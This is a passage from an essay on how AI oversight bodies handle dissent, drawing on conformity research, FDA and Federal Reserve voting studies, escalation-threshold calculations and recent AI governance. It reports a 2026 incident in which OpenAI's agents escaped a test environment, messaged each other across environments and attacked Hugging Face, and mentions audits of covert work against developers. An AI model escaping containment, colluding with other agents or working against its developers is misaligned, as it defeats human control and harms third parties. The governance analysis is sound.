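MacBride calls this person a devil's advocate, but the example is someone who has seen a real problem at a previous company, so the dissent is authentic. The study also relied on members' own ratings of conflict, and people may remember less conflict when a project has gone well. In the pilot experiment, by contrast, groups with three different favourites did as well as groups split two against one (43% and 44%). The students had no stake in which pilot got the job, which may have kept their disagreements from becoming personal.

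The drawback of disagreement that matters most to a developer is probably a false alarm that delays a safe model. The pilot experiment can't measure this, because the obvious choice was always wrong and disagreement could only help. Greitemeyer and colleagues included a decision in which the obvious choice was right. Groups chose correctly 89% of the time, and assigning advocates had no significant effect. But with 14 groups in each condition, the researchers could easily have missed moderate harm.

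### Language models as critics

The risk of assigning a dissenter is clearer in the HiddenBench experiments described earlier, where telling one AI agent to dissent helped the groups that usually failed but badly harmed the groups that usually succeeded. An assigned critic pushes a group away from its preferred option whether that option is good or bad. An oversight body that is right about most releases would need some way to tell which of its decisions need an assigned critic.

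If a human panel assigned a language model to be devil's advocate, everyone would know that it was objecting on instruction, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that people would then defend their position instead of reconsidering it. The model would still have some advantages over a human in that role, since it has no career to protect and its objections would not make anyone resent a colleague. The panel would have more reason to pay attention if a model reviewed the evidence separately, without orders to disagree, and reached a different conclusion. The medical diagnoses described earlier suggest that models and people make different enough mistakes for such disagreements to be informative. It is harder to predict whether members of an oversight body would treat a model's conclusion as sincere.

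A human chair could borrow a rule from the program that Babu and colleagues used to steer AI agents and use a devil's advocate only in meetings where everyone agrees before anyone has explained why.

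## When a lone dissenter speaks, and how votes count the warning

A devil's advocate is little help to a member who is the only one to notice a real problem. Complementary selection puts members in this position more often because their areas overlap less.

### The cost of less overlap

The four candidates compared earlier show how large this effect can be. A and B, the top two scorers, are both good at spotting deceptive models, while D's strength is skipped procedures. Suppose a problem that both members notice surfaces with probability b, and a problem that only one notices surfaces with probability s. Then

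P(surfaced) = b · P(both notice) + s · P(exactly one notices)

| | A and B | A and D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both notice | 29.3% | 11.3% |
| Exactly one notices | 38.0% | 64.0% |
| Surfaced if b = 90% and s = 50% | 45.4% | 42.2% |
| Surfaced if b = 90% and s = 70% | 53.0% | 55.0% |

A and D notice more problems than A and B, but A and B surface more if lone warnings get through only half the time. Replacing B with D loses 18 percentage points of problems that both members would have noticed and gains 26 points of problems that only one notices. The swap therefore surfaces more problems only if s, the chance that a lone warning gets through, is more than 18/26, or about 69%, of b, the chance that a shared warning does. If b is 90%, s must be more than about 62%.

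The threshold is a little lower if a second witness helps only by giving the warning another chance to get through. If each member gets a warning through with probability s, independently of the other, then b = 1 − (1 − s)² and A and D do better whenever s is above about 56%. But a second witness probably helps more than that, since each member may be bolder when the other agrees, and colleagues may take the pair more seriously.

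### Speaking against everyone else

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. People working alone almost never got it wrong. In the main experiment, each participant answered after several of Asch's accomplices, who all gave the same wrong answer on some rounds. On those rounds, participants gave the wrong answer about 37% of the time.

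When one of the accomplices gave the right answer, participants made only about a quarter as many errors. Errors rose again if that accomplice joined the majority partway through. Even an accomplice who gave a wrong answer different from the majority's made it easier for participants to say what they saw, so part of the pressure came from unanimity.

Asch's participants gave the right answer about 63% of the time alone and 91% of the time with an ally. With those values for s and b, both pairs of candidates would surface about 51% of problems. This estimate is unreliable because judging lines has little in common with judging AI systems. Asch's participants also had reason to doubt themselves, since they could see that everyone had looked at the same lines. A biosecurity specialist whose colleagues have noticed nothing can reasonably conclude that they didn't know what to look for. But those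 colleagues can't confirm the finding by looking again, and the specialist may have to go on working with them for years.

Asch also found that participants conformed much less when they wrote their answers privately. This is another reason for an oversight body to collect written findings before it meets. A member who has written down a concern would have to withdraw it to conform, which is harder than staying quiet.

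### Voting in turn

The US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees recommend whether to approve new drugs and medical devices. Until 2007, their members voted aloud one after another and explained their votes, so a member with doubts might hear six colleagues vote yes first.

Going along with earlier voters can be rational. Suppose nine reviewers vote in turn, each has a 75% chance of judging a release correctly, and safe and unsafe releases are equally common. The first two vote to release, but the third privately thinks the release is unsafe. Each opinion shifts the odds by a factor of three, so two in favour and one against leave odds of 3 to 1 that the release is safe, and the third reviewer votes yes. The fourth can work out that the third would have voted yes in any case, so the fourth learns nothing from that vote and is in the same position as the third. The fourth and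 everyone after therefore vote yes too. Economists call this herding. In this example, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 5% if the reviewers all vote at once.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the FDA's 2007 switch to simultaneous voting to estimate how often hearing earlier votes swayed panel members. About half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and about 9% of the votes cast in turn changed as a result. The data covered 10,466 votes on 813 questions, or about 13 per question, so roughly one vote changed per question. The 9% figure comes from a statistical model, because nobody can observe how a member would have voted without hearing the others.

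Newham and Midjord estimated that 55% of temporary members were willing to follow earlier votes, compared with 38% of regular members. This complicates complementary selection, because a specialist who joins for a single review is often there to supply knowledge that the regular members lack. Patient representatives were the least likely to follow others, though they had less precise information than the regular members.

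Herds can also form around the right answer. In Newham and Midjord's model, simultaneous voting does better on average because, in rare cases, a herd forms around the wrong one.

### How the voting rule changed the discussion

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines transcripts of 563 FDA committee meetings held between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the committees switched to simultaneous voting, in which members pressed electronic buttons at the same time and explained their votes only afterwards. After the switch, 26% were unanimous. The drop is smaller after adjusting for differences in the products, questions and committees, with the unanimous share falling from 44.5% to 32.1%.

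Herding was probably only part of the reason. When members vote at the same time, they can't learn their colleagues' views from earlier votes, so they need to ask beforehand. After the change, the share of questions that mentioned another voting member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and members' speaking time became more equal. The discussions also ranged more widely, which statistically accounts for about half of the fall in unanimity. The study measured breadth indirectly, by how widely the words in each transcript were spread in meaning, and a wider spread doesn't guarantee that anyone mentioned a fact only they knew.

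The same measure gives some support to complementary selection. Committees with more varied professions had broader discussions. So did committees whose members had attended more meetings together, which fits the laboratory finding that acquaintances pool information better than strangers do.

Recommendations may have improved as well. Of the drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label, 14 of the 43 that committees reviewed before the change later received one, compared with 6 of the 68 reviewed after it. Committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they hadn't simply become stricter. Withdrawals from the market fell from 6 of 70 drugs to 5 of 145, a difference that could be due to chance.

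All the committees changed their voting at the same time, which left no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules during those years, and later drugs had less time for safety problems to emerge. After adjusting for both, the study still finds a statistically significant fall in new boxed warnings. But the estimated reduction in the rate of these warnings is 94%, which is hard to attribute to the voting change alone.

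Simultaneous voting also doesn't change the order in which members speak. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* looks at split votes on an FDA panel for heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. Members seated where they spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. If members simply followed those who spoke before them, late speakers would be in the minority less often. One possible explanation is that early speakers persuade each other, leaving later speakers in the minority. An oversight body could vary the speaking order from meeting to meeting, or let the member with the most worrying written finding speak first.

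### How rarely boards vote against management

Directors have more formal power than the FDA's advisers, but they seldom vote against the chief executive. For *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) read a year of minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive in 2.5% of cases and had only one option before them in 99% of the matters they discussed.

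The minutes recorded what each person said, so they help to show concerns that don't appear in the votes. In a 2011 draft, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe two boards that thought the chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One demanded cuts. At the other, the chief executive replied that interfering came close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved the budget. Both boards had discussed the same kind of problem, but only the first board's vote reflects that.

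Individual directors rarely dissented either, and only 3.3% of decisions were not unanimous. Some of this agreement must be harmless, because managers avoid proposing what the board will reject and directors can settle their objections before voting. The boards did ask for more information on 8% of the matters discussed. In 63% of meetings, they asked for more information, took some initiative of their own or withheld full support from the chief executive. Directors seem to find it easier to ask a question than to vote no, and a rule that lets a single member demand an inquiry would make use of that.

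Government-controlled companies may differ from AI developers, although the draft notes that interviews with directors of large listed companies gave similar results. The draft also describes a case that should worry anyone who relies on a board for oversight. A chief executive stopped reporting the company's operating figures to the board as they got worse. The board eventually made clear that the executive was no longer welcome, but the public learned only that the executive had accepted a job elsewhere.

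The committee that sets American interest rates shows the same gap between opinions and votes. Its members say which policy they prefer before they vote. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) reports that between 1970 and 2008, 22% of these stated preferences differed from the final decision, while only 7% of formal votes were dissents. The gap doesn't measure silence exactly, because some people who state preferences don't have a vote that year.

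Dissenting may also reduce a member's influence. *How the Fed makes decisions*, by Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, reports that after members dissented, their preferences had less effect on later decisions. The researchers interpret this as an implicit penalty, although members might also save their dissents for times when the committee is already moving away from them. If there is a penalty, it would affect a member who covers a field alone the most, because that member would have to object every time a problem arose in the field, and colleagues might listen less each time. A member employed by the developer could also fear dismissal.

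### Recording dissent and publishing it

Federal Reserve staff taped the interest-rate committee's meetings for years to help write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that transcripts of past meetings existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish these and all future transcripts after a five-year delay. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

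Dissent declined after the decision to publish. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that the decision changed members' incentives to voice disagreement, a result later researchers describe as a fall in open disagreement with the chair. Iaryczower and colleagues, who studied a longer period, found that the committee's Washington-based governors disagreed with the chair about 29% of the time before publication. That rate then fell by about ten percentage points, and the rate among regional bank presidents fell by much less.

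But members also prepared more. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) compared newer members with more experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more reputation to gain or lose. After publication began, newer members brought more numbers and a wider range of topics to the opening discussion of the economy, which they could prepare for. In the less scripted policy debate, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Their colleagues still took up their topics more than before, which suggests that what they said had become more informative.

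Iaryczower and colleagues go further and estimate that publication made members' recommendations more accurate overall. In their model, members who want to look competent and unbiased suppress a personal leaning towards high or low interest rates, and the accuracy gained from this outweighs the accuracy lost to conformity. Recommendations improved in recessions and got worse in booms. No one can observe which recommendation was correct, so the estimate depends on the model being right.

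It is unclear whether publication would help an AI oversight body. It would help if it made members prepare more carefully or feel less free to favour a developer. It would do harm if it made them keep quiet about half-formed suspicions, which may be all that anyone has when an AI system starts to fail in a new way. As with reappointment at the Bank of England, the effect would depend largely on whom the members hoped to impress.

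A body can record dissent without publishing it. Any member could have the right to attach a written minority opinion to the advice that decision-makers receive. A warning would then surface even if every other member rejected it, which would raise s directly. Some evidence suggests that decision-makers notice disagreement. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* reports that the FDA followed 97.4% of its committees' unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of majority ones. But contested products are also harder to judge, so the dissenting votes may not have caused the difference.

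### How much one voice should count

An ordinary vote gives a specialist the same weight as someone who knows nothing about the subject. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, set out a better rule for members who judge independently and know how reliable they are. If a member's probability of being right is c, the weight of that member's vote should be

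w = log(c / (1 − c))

In one example, one person is 76% confident that a suspect is innocent, and two others are each 51% confident that the suspect is guilty. A majority vote gives a guilty verdict. The weighted vote gives 1.15 for innocence and 0.08 for guilt (0.04 from each person), so the group should conclude, with 75% confidence, that the suspect is innocent. By the same rule, a specialist who is right 90% of the time outweighs five colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, but not six.

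Meyen and colleagues then had seven groups of three students judge whether sequences of coloured discs came from a fair or a biased coin. Each student saw a different sequence. After talking, the groups were about as accurate as the weighted rule predicted, though they weighted members somewhat more equally than the rule does. These results give some hope that colleagues will listen to a lone member who is sure. But people judge their own confidence well in this task, and few AI specialists have had enough feedback to know whether they are right 90% of the time or 60%.

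Groups do worse when their members differ greatly in ability. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments in which pairs tried to spot a faint difference between images. Pairs did better than their better member when the two had similar ability, but not when their abilities were very different. The researchers' explanation is that "I'm sure" conveys both how strong the speaker's impression was and how reliable the speaker is, and the listener can't separate the two. In their model, a pair does worse than its better member alone if the weaker member is less than about 40% as sensitive as the stronger one.

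Complementary selection creates such gaps on purpose, so a specialist who raises a concern might do well to state separately what the finding is, how clear the evidence is, and how often similar findings have turned out to be real.

### How many members it should take

The *escalation threshold* is the number of members who must raise a concern before the body has to act on it. If n members each raise a concern with probability p, independently of one another, the probability that at least k of them do so is given by the binomial formula:

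P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of n members. Suppose a body has nine members who each notice a real problem 30% of the time and raise a false alarm for 5% of sound releases. The last column of the table assumes one release in twenty has a serious problem.

| Members needed | Real problems escalated | Sound releases escalated | Share of escalations that are real |
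| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 96% | 37% | 12% |
| Two | 80% | 7% | 37% |
| Three | 54% | 0.8% | 77% |
| Five (a majority) | 10% | under 0.01% | 99% |

A majority rule almost never stops a sound release, but it lets through nine in ten of the dangerous ones, because on average only 2.7 of the nine members notice a real problem and a majority takes five. Escalating when at least two members object looks like a good compromise. It prevents 80% of the false alarms that a one-member rule would cause and still escalates 80% of real problems.

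That compromise suits a body whose members are interchangeable. If exactly one of these nine members raises a concern, the chance of a real problem falls from 5% to under 3%, because the other eight could have noticed the problem too and said nothing. But if the warning comes from the only biosecurity specialist, and the other members can't recognise biosecurity problems, their silence isn't evidence either way. If the specialist notices 80% of such problems and raises false alarms over 5% of sound releases, and one release in twenty has a biosecurity problem, the specialist's lone warning raises the chance of one from 5% to 46%.

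A body chosen for complementary strengths should therefore have a lower threshold than one chosen for individual merit. If both members of a pair had to raise a concern before it counted, candidates A and B would catch at most 29.3% of problems, and A and D at most 11.3%. Requiring A and D to agree would lose more than the appointer gained by picking them for their coverage.

### When judgments are correlated

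The binomial formula assumes independence, but reviewers tend to find the same problems hard, as the difficulty functions showed. Suppose half of the real problems are easy and half are hard, and each of the nine members notices 50% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each member still notices 30% on average. Suppose also that a tenth of sound releases look suspicious, and each member raises a false alarm over 32% of those and 2% of the rest. The average false alarm rate is still 5%.

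| Members needed | Real problems, independent | Real problems, correlated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 96% | 81% | 37% | 25% |
| Two | 80% | 60% | 7% | 10% |
| Three | 54% | 48% | 0.8% | 6% |
| Five | 10% | 25% | under 0.01% | 1.3% |

Correlation makes the choice of threshold matter less, because members tend to raise concerns together or not at all. If all nine always agree, every threshold catches 30% of problems and has a 5% false alarm rate. When the correlation is weaker, low thresholds still catch fewer problems than the formula predicts, and high thresholds wrongly stop more releases. When three members share a mistaken suspicion, their agreement can look like strong confirmation. Members who follow one another add to the correlation, so written findings and simultaneous votes also make the number of concerns more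 informative.

### Second specialists and two thresholds

The most direct way to give a lone specialist an ally is to appoint two people in each field. Suppose problems are equally common in four fields, and each specialist notices 80% of the problems in their own field and none in the others. As before, a problem surfaces 90% of the time if two members notice it and 50% of the time if only one does.

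| Body | Problems noticed | Problems surfaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four members, one in each field | 80% | 40.0% |
| Four members, two in each of two fields | 48% | 36.8% |
| Eight members, two in each field | 96% | 73.6% |
| Four members, one in each field, with lone warnings surfacing 90% of the time | 80% | 72.0% |

With only four seats, appointing two specialists per field is worth losing two fields only if lone warnings surface less than 45% of the time. Adding four more members would nearly double the number of problems that surface, but the body could get almost the same improvement by changing its rules so that lone warnings got through as often as joint ones. The calculation leaves out another benefit of a second specialist, who can tell colleagues when the first is mistaken. The body might keep second seats for the fields where a false alarm would be most damaging, or consult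 an outside specialist when it needs to check a warning.

A body can also set two thresholds, so that one member's concern is enough to start an inquiry but stopping the release takes a majority vote after everyone has seen the results. In the example with nine independent members, 96% of real problems would lead to an inquiry. Suppose the inquiry makes the evidence clear enough for each member to recognise a real problem 80% of the time. If the members still judge independently, a majority will vote to stop 98% of the dangerous releases that reach an inquiry, or 94% of all dangerous releases. If they all read the evidence in the same way, the body will stop 77%. If a weak inquiry lets each member recognise only half of the real problems, the body will stop about 48%. A majority rule without an inquiry stops 10%.

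The drawback is that this body would open many inquiries. Over forty releases, it would open about sixteen, and only about two would concern a real problem. A member who objected to everything would raise the number to forty, so the body might require a written reason for each request and limit how many each member can make. Many of the inquiries could be short, since checking a concern may only require asking the developer for a test log.

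## How AI oversight bodies are chosen and what dissent reaches them

An oversight body can settle a concern by asking for a test log only if its rules require the developer to hand the log over. The rules also determine who picks the members, who can remove them, whether they can stop a release, and whether outsiders learn that they disagreed. Several AI oversight bodies have published some of these rules, but much less is public about their disagreements.

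### Rules for choosing and removing members

A company's directors can appoint an ethics board's first members themselves or set up a separate committee to do it. Schuett and colleagues think a committee is often better, because a bad first appointment can threaten the whole board. They also think the board will be more independent if it then appoints its own new members, since a company that keeps this power can change the board's direction over time. But members may choose people who think as they do, so the board's blind spots could remain after the original members leave.

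Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a board member require a special majority and a specific reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. Nobody should be able to remove a member over the substance of a decision. This rule gives less protection to employees on an internal board, who could keep their seats and still lose a promotion.

The paper advises companies to weigh candidates' expertise, diversity, seniority and public image. It says most boards will probably need technical, ethical and legal knowledge, and suggests that varied perspectives make someone more likely to identify an unprecedented risk. This is partly complementary selection, but it classifies candidates by background rather than by what they would miss. A board with an engineer, an ethicist and a lawyer might still have nobody who would notice a skipped safety procedure.

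Schuett and colleagues also propose that a board could be a contact point for whistleblowers. In their example, an engineer finds a severe flaw in a model, but the research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. A board that hears from the engineer directly no longer depends on the company's briefing. But employees have to trust the board and know that they can go to it.

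### Google's council and Axon's board

In 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times a year and publish summaries of its discussions. Employees petitioned to remove two members whose appointments were controversial, another member resigned publicly in protest, and Google closed the council a week after announcing it. The council probably never reviewed anything. Anyone choosing members for a wide range of views therefore also has to consider whether the other members and the company's staff will accept the people who hold those views.

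Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an 11-member ethics board that held two official meetings a year. The board lasted three years and published two annual reports. In June 2022, Axon announced that it would develop Taser-armed drones for use in schools, without consulting the board. Nine of the 11 members resigned. Reuters reported at the time that Axon had halted the project.

The resignations are a documented case of members publicly opposing a plan that Axon then dropped. The plan also drew other criticism, so it is hard to say how much the resignations contributed. By resigning, the members also lost any influence over Axon's next decision. Axon later set up a new council, which Schuett and colleagues describe as giving feedback on a limited number of products.

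### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's board has much stronger protections. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees. The trustees appoint the board's members and manage the company that contracts with those members. A special committee chose the first members. A committee of the board now proposes new ones, and anyone may suggest a candidate. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and the bylaws require geographic diversity.

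The board decides by a majority of the members present. Members may not abstain when deciding a case, which removes one easy way to avoid an argument. They receive minutes within a week, but the board doesn't publish them. It does publish its decisions, which often explain what a minority of members thought. Outsiders can rarely see such disagreements, or the reasons for them, in the bodies that review AI models.

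An AI developer could copy most of this structure, but it might not work as well. Members of Meta's board can look at a disputed post themselves, and Meta can usually restore or remove it later. Members reviewing an AI model depend on tests the developer ran, and the developer can't undo the harm if a released model helps someone make a weapon. Majority voting also works poorly when only one member can recognise a danger.

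### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's main oversight body is a committee of directors. The first version, announced in May 2024, included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and made recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI reorganised it later that year, and Altman left the committee. OpenAI then listed its members as Zico Kolter, who heads a university machine-learning department and became chair; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to command the US military's Cyber Command (Fortune, 2025); and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

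Those four careers look complementary, although none of them is in biosecurity. OpenAI may not have chosen the four people as a set. A committee of directors can draw only on existing board members, and companies choose directors for many reasons besides their ability to spot dangerous models.

The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit, which the committee belongs to, kept control of the new company under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). According to Delaware News (2025), the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

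In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell reporters whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He answered the question six months later, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups, quotes his testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Kolter also said that its questions or requests for more data had held up a model before the final review on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

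This is the best evidence on record that an AI oversight body has changed a developer's decisions about releasing models. It also resembles the minutes of the Israeli company boards, whose directors asked for information far more often than they voted against the chief executive. But the testimony doesn't include which models the committee delayed, what it was worried about, or whether its members agreed. The number of releases the committee has reviewed isn't public either. Two formal delays would suggest an assertive committee if it had reviewed ten releases, but not if it had reviewed a hundred.

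Not For Private Gain was written by critics of OpenAI who considered the 2025 restructuring a major loss for the public, but several of its concerns are about simple facts. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help with oversight, although the committee's members are all part-time. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so almost the same people governed the nonprofit and the company it oversees. Two directors who joined in 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval or the document that defines its authority, so outsiders can't tell what the committee can approve or reject.

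### What staff noticed before the Hugging Face attack

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain pieces together what OpenAI's staff had seen beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
| --- | --- |
| May | A team noticed AI agents from separate test environments exchanging messages, but didn't understand the significance |
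| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server, which the company then patched |
| July 7 | The company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |

About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

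People at OpenAI had therefore noticed parts of the problem weeks earlier. If different teams noticed different parts, the case would resemble a hidden profile. Or some people may have seen most of the problem and underestimated it. It isn't public whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier events, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee failed to act or never had the chance. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the company's investigation.

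OpenAI may since have divided this kind of knowledge among more teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July. OpenAI denies disbanding it, but does not dispute that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate areas such as biological and cyber risk. Constantin's article concludes that no single team has a full view of the risks, while OpenAI points out that the leaders of this research all report to its head of safety. If the work is organised this way, a danger that spans two areas may be noticed only if the head of safety connects the reports.

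In August, OpenAI slowed work on an unreleased model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's internal evaluations could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities, so its safety framework required it to slow down. This cautious decision isn't evidence of dissent, because the committee may have pressed for it or only heard about it.

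### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded a research organisation and advised the US government on testing AI models. In its announcement, the foundation called Christiano an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate and said that governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

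That comes unusually close to saying that the board wanted someone who would disagree. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. Christiano writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, but that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

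Christiano is much more worried than most forecasters. In the survey described earlier, the median expert thought that even if AI progressed rapidly, there was a 1% chance by 2030 that it would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. Christiano's estimates are for a different event, humans permanently losing control of superintelligent AI, but Christiano believes that most people could die if that happened. The estimates of 4% for the first year and 15% over three years imply that the danger will grow. A steady 4% a year would add up to 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96³), so reaching 15% takes about 6% in each of the second and third years. Christiano describes the figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

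By the standards of Nemeth's experiments, Christiano is a good choice, because the dissent is authentic and predates the appointment. Colleagues may still find it easy to discount. They know what Christiano thinks about AI in general, so they may learn less from an objection to a particular model than they would if Nakasone or Seligman raised it. And if the risk of catastrophe is 4% a year, any given year will probably pass without one, so even a member who is exactly right about the danger may look like an alarmist.

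The appointment also affects the committee's independence. Christiano attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. This appears to satisfy a condition of the restructuring, which gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano still knows the company from the inside, so the committee has gained a specialist with past ties to the people under review. Li's study of grant reviewers suggests that such ties can be worth accepting for the expertise. In government work, Christiano will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

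### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

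Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking a story to the press and say they don't believe they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, while OpenAI was still writing its rules for such work. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, Balesni discussed this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang was authorised to access an executive's email for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes.

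Outsiders can't tell which account is right. But other employees' willingness to speak depends on what they believe happened, so the dismissals could discourage warnings even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Korbak and colleagues say that former colleagues have become afraid, and that people can't tell what is allowed if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next. These claims come from people with a grievance, and nobody has published a measure of how much less employees now say. The letter also says that open disagreement had been common at the company, and gives the example of a petition about the pace of AI development that 394 employees had signed.

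The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help, whichever account is true, because a cautious employee who doesn't know the limits will stay well inside them. The letter also asks the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors and to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor.

The letter shows that a warning can reach the committee without passing through management. But the researchers sent it only after losing their jobs, when they had less to fear and no longer had access to the company's systems. The letter is public, but the committee's proceedings are confidential, so it is unclear what the committee thought of it.

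### The embedded assessors

On September 12, 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which study whether AI systems behave dangerously, and Goodfire, which analyses how models work internally. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of what OpenAI and Apollo Research published about the terms of the assessments. Transluce announced its own terms.

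| Assessor | What it examines | Selected terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
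| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |

The four assessors study different questions with different methods, an approach the railway-signalling experiment supports. Their work also overlaps in places. For example, Apollo Research and Transluce both look at OpenAI's evaluations, so each could back up the other's findings. But all four projects concern whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring works. None is mainly about biological weapons or whether managers follow the company's safety procedures. Mowshowitz calls them four good picks, which seems fair for the chosen subject, but OpenAI chose both the subject and the assessors.

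OpenAI must also approve each embedded staff member, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable, but a developer could also use such a right to keep out an awkward critic, though nothing on record suggests that OpenAI has done so. Transluce takes no payment for the work, which removes one reason to be lenient. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

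### What the assessors may see and publish

Transluce's staff can see the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read transcripts from past training and test runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

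Disagreements about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, Transluce can go to the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings, including anything that OpenAI removes from the public version. A serious problem in an internal-only model could therefore reach the committee, which has the power to act, but stay hidden from everyone else. The response would then depend on a few part-time directors with no known staff.

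Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for a finding, but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research may also say how the redactions affected its conclusions. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. However, readers still can't judge the removed evidence for themselves.

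Under a different rule, Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This prevents an assessor from publishing a rumour as fact. It also means that one engineer's account of a hidden danger won't reach the public unless the employer confirms it or a second source supports it, which is in effect an escalation threshold of two. Apollo Research can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which softens the rule a little.

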